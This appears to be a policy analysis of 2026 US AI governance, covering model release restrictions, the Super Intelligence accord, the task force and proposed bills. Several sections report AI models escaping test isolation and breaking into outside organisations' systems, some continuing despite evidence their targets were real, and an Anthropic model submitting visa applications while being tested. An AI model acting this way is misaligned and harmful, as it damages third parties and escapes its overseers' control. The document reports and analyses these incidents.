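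In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to ensure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", the Miami Herald reported. OpenAI agreed to the request, but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

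After more tests by CAISI, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, two weeks after news of the request broke. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing a source, that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official also said the June order bars mandatory licensing, which goes further than the order's disclaimer.

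### What agencies delivered

CISA moved fastest, issuing a directive on security updates on June 10, eight days after the signing. The directive ranks flaws by risk. Federal agencies must fix the most dangerous ones within three days and check whether intruders have already used them, according to CyberScoop. They have 180 days to meet the new timelines in full. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the agency's reasoning that AI increases the number of known flaws and shortens the time before attackers use them. The directive binds only federal agencies, but CISA encouraged everyone else to follow it.

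The clearinghouse was due by July 2. The White House (2026) announced it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. Officials may have set it up on time and publicized it later. CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) reported that officials declined to name the companies involved, but WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing center, confirmed in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it was taking part.

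Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a vulnerability. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. Companies may also hesitate to contribute. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that reported its own flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The unanswered question about data protection is serious because any foreign intelligence service would want a list of unpatched flaws in the country's banks and utilities.

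The voluntary framework was due on August 1. Two days later the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents. Officials went over the framework with industry on August 4, and only participating companies were to see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House had still not published it as of September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

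It is therefore hard to establish which companies joined. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part, but a company can attend a meeting without agreeing to hand over its next model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies. There seems to have been no public report by early December 2026 that the NSA had designated a covered frontier model, but this may be only weak evidence that it had not, since the tests are classified. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 predate the framework, so they do not show how it works in practice.

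### Oversight, light touch or pressure

Many observers saw the order as a change of direction. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) described it as a shift from a hands-off approach, and Semafor wrote of a turn toward "AI interventionism". The order's text alone gives little support to this view, since the Action Plan had already proposed voluntary testing and the order still imposes no duty on developers. Officials' actions that June are stronger evidence. Within a month of signing an order much milder than Biden's, the Trump administration had taken one leading model off the market and slowed the release of another.

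CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* came to the opposite conclusion, that the people who want to speed up AI development were still in charge. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, likewise found no new mandatory regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* agrees, contrasting industry partnership to Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and arguing that the aim is to deploy the best and safest technology quickly. This description of the order is accurate, since nearly every binding instruction in it addresses an agency, and the few that concern developers tell officials to design something that companies can turn down.

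It is less convincing as a description of the policy. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the White House's request, and no threat against it is on the public record. But Commerce had just shut down a competitor's best models with a letter, and OpenAI would have had to weigh the chance of getting one too when deciding whether to refuse. Sacks evidently thought the government had gone too far. After the GPT-5.6 request, he warned publicly that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

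Other critics are less concerned with how much the government intervenes than with the lack of rules when it does. Just Security called this approach the "Chokepoint State" and argued that the order could give officials open-ended control of the market if companies went along with it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute. That would be a stricter frontier model rule than California's SB 53 or anything in Biden's order.

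The government faced some legal limits. Commerce had to cite a statute, a company could sue, and both restrictions ended within weeks. But those limits work slowly, and a court has little to review when the government only makes a request. The Commerce letter amounted to a frontier model rule while it lasted, though it applied to one company and arrived after release. The GPT-5.6 request was not binding, but it delayed a launch, which no earlier federal rule had done.

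Outsiders can't tell whether the voluntary framework now works as a license, because they can't check what happens to a company that refuses. There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a description of what the NSA looks for could help attackers and let developers train their models to the test. That reasoning doesn't apply to how long a review lasts or how officials choose trusted partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria or the companies involved. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". By then, AI developers had begun to disclose that their own models had broken into outside systems during tests, which gave lawmakers a new reason to worry.

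## Model break-ins, a voluntary accord and a task force, July to December 2026

In July 2026, the month the White House announced its clearinghouse for software flaws, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had reached its production systems and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and credentials.

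Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems during tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models continued despite evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic judged this reckless and misaligned, meaning contrary to what a developer wants from its model, but found no attempt to conceal it. Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported break-ins by Google's model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

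These cases fit poorly into a policy built on defense and prosecution. The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking law applies to people who gain access knowingly or intentionally. If the testers believed they were running a simulation, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone who meant to break into a real company. Victims and states can still sue, as California did in November, but only after the damage is done.

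Better defenses would have helped the victims, since a human attacker might have used the same weaknesses. But the developers were best placed to prevent the break-ins, because they decide how to isolate a model, who monitors the test and when to stop it. The June order's voluntary framework barely covers those decisions, because it gives the government access to a model only shortly before release, and a model can break out of a test long before then.

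### The accord of September 29

On September 14, five days after the last of Anthropic's four disclosures, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The remark was about extinction rather than hacking. Two weeks later he hosted technology executives in Washington and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", although researchers usually reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability. An executive order he signed the same day as the accord directs federal agencies to use Trump's term.

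The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, the company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement.

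The accord covers what happens inside a company well before a model is released, which the June order did not address. Its structure resembles the way public companies control their accounts, with internal checks, an outside auditor and an audit committee on the board. But the accord has no law behind it. Federal law requires public companies to have the outside audit, a regulator inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

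Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino found no new regulatory requirements in it. A company that signed the accord and then ignored it would break no rule by doing so. But if it advertised its compliance, the Federal Trade Commission could act against it for deceiving customers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

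Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text partly supports Amodei's view, since it states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. It also commits the companies to meet regularly and develop standards together.

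According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report weakened the case for self-policing. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the problem but nobody with the power to make management listen. A board committee and an outside auditor might have that power if they are independent in practice. However, the companies choose and pay the auditors, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

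Libertarians have been friendlier to the approach. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier models unanswered. The Joint Commitment may be the accord under another name.

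### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members.

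The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the group would also prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). That aim leaves room for regulation, but it suggests that any member who wants a binding rule will have to show that it wouldn't slow the industry down.

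The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started the 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The deadline therefore falls in mid-February 2027. Members agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last is the most interesting here because it makes the behavior of a developer's own model a separate problem from cybersecurity. According to the White House, members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

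The leaders took a harder tone with AI developers that week, warning that late notification, inadequate fixes and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications while being tested. Michael was to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were to run a working group on the accord.

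It is unclear what the government would do to a company that reported late, since neither the warning nor the accord specifies a penalty. But Ferguson can open consumer protection cases and Michael's department buys a great deal of AI, so a developer might reasonably take the warning seriously. The government has used coercive power against a developer for another reason. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military and surveillance uses of Claude, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

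CISA has been missing from the task force's public work. Trump assigned the group to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organizations, which is much of CISA's job, yet Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found the agency "nowhere to be seen". Experts told Geller a month later that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency may be contributing out of public view, but a water utility that wants to report a strange intrusion already has a relationship with CISA and probably has none with the director of national intelligence.

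### Who can safely report what

The task force set up three subcommittees at its first meeting, according to EconoTimes. One coordinates with private infrastructure operators, one handles incident reporting and response, and one deals with law enforcement. On November 12 members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers, which would cover reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. EconoTimes, relaying a Reuters report, described these as possible approaches, not an adopted rule.

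If the developer standards became compulsory, they would restore part of what Biden's order required and add a duty to report incidents, which the order lacked. If they stay voluntary, they will depend on companies choosing to disclose damaging information about themselves. Infrastructure operators have a different problem, because a bank, for example, may want to warn others about an attack but worry that its report will be used in a lawsuit.

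The 2015 information-sharing law addresses that worry by allowing a bank, for example, to pass on the address an AI agent was using without risking a suit for sharing it. The law's latest extension, approved on September 2, runs only until December 11, and that date had not changed when EconoTimes reported on the November meeting.

Sharing warnings would still be legal after expiry, but companies' lawyers would have to weigh the risks under other laws each time, and a warning that takes a week to clear is of little use against an automated attack. The task force can ask operators to report without fear, but only an act of Congress can grant them immunity.

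Renewing the law would do less to encourage reports of model break-ins, because it protects the sharing of threat information and not the conduct that caused the incident. If a developer's model broke into a hospital, the law might protect the developer for sharing technical details with other hospitals, but the affected hospital could still sue over the break-in. Developers would therefore still have a reason to stay quiet, and only a reporting requirement would take away that option.

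### Guardrails without "robust regulation"

Trump's position moved somewhat in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if by "guardrails" he meant something like the accord, which companies adopt voluntarily.

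The task force's next step fits that reading. On December 3 its leaders met the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and set the first dates for carrying out the accord. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are to follow by January 31, 2027. The wording on board committees is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that companies "will aim to" have a committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

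The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The "minimum" standards are also internal, so six companies could each adopt a different minimum.

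### The PHP flaws

The October flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, were a more ordinary cybersecurity emergency. PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on October 21. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before the fixes were in place. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), knew of no mass exploitation.

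CISA's June directive on rapid patching suits this kind of emergency, but it doesn't apply to the private companies, schools and town councils that run most websites. The task force met on November 12, three weeks after the patches, and the public account of the meeting mentions reporting and developer standards but no restriction on models in response to the PHP emergency.

That restraint is defensible. The models helped researchers find the flaws before any known attack, and a rule denying researchers such models might have left the flaws for someone else to find. The danger came from the leak and from the time it takes to update millions of websites, and faster patching addresses both better than a licensing system would. The episode does provide a modest argument for frontier model rules, because developers currently decide whether to warn the people who maintain widely used software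 that a new model can find flaws like these. A few weeks' warning could help them a great deal.

### Three proposals for binding rules

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would go further than the reporting requirement in Biden's order.

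The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

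All three conflict with the White House's March recommendations to Congress because they would create a regulator and leave stronger state laws in place. Their prospects may improve after the midterm elections, which WilmerHale expects to bring more congressional oversight of AI companies, but Trump could still veto them.

The SAFE AI Act looks strongest against break-ins like the summer's, in which a model escapes during testing. Its evaluators inside the company might notice a badly isolated test beforehand, and its liability provisions would give the developer a financial reason to isolate the test properly. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies at release, which would be too late. Approval would matter more for a model that helps criminals after release.

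Supporters of binding rules also argue that voluntary ones tend to become permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating soft law as a lasting solution could produce a decade of commitments with no enforceable accountability. The accord is open to this criticism, although it is only two months old and its first deadlines haven't arrived. Many people also doubt that anyone could enforce rules on such a fast-moving technology. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that developers can work under constraints that outsiders verify and audit. The six signatories have in effect conceded part of this by agreeing to outside audits. It would be odd for them to argue that audits are impossible, though they could still object to a particular regulator or to a power to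 block releases.

### The administration's case

The administration's main argument is still competition with China. If American companies have to wait for approval while Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead. This is a serious objection to the MONITOR Act and to limits on the pace of progress. It is a much weaker objection to requiring companies to report break-ins or isolate models during tests, which would take little time unless a company had been skipping precautions.

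American rules also can't control models that foreign companies release for anyone to download. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that downloadable models are about half a year behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If so, holding back an American model would give defenders only some months before criminals had something similar. That time could be valuable if defenders used it to patch their systems, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. But the limits of American rules abroad hardly matter for the break-ins, because the models belonged to American companies that were testing them, and federal law can apply to those companies whatever Chinese developers do.

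Regulatory capture is also a risk, in line with Vance's warning about incumbents, because large developers may help write the rules. They would have an incentive to capture a regulator that could block models. The accord has the same problem, since six of the industry's most powerful companies meet regularly to agree on its standards. Congress could at least exempt small developers and hold public hearings on the standards.

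The administration's best argument is probably the one for fast deployment. Defenders need capable models as much as attackers do, and a short list of trusted partners can't cover nearly all the systems that need protection. The PHP audits show the benefit of letting researchers use strong models. They don't show how early the public should get the most dangerous ones, because attackers can put a new model to work in days, while a hospital or small utility may need months to install a fix.
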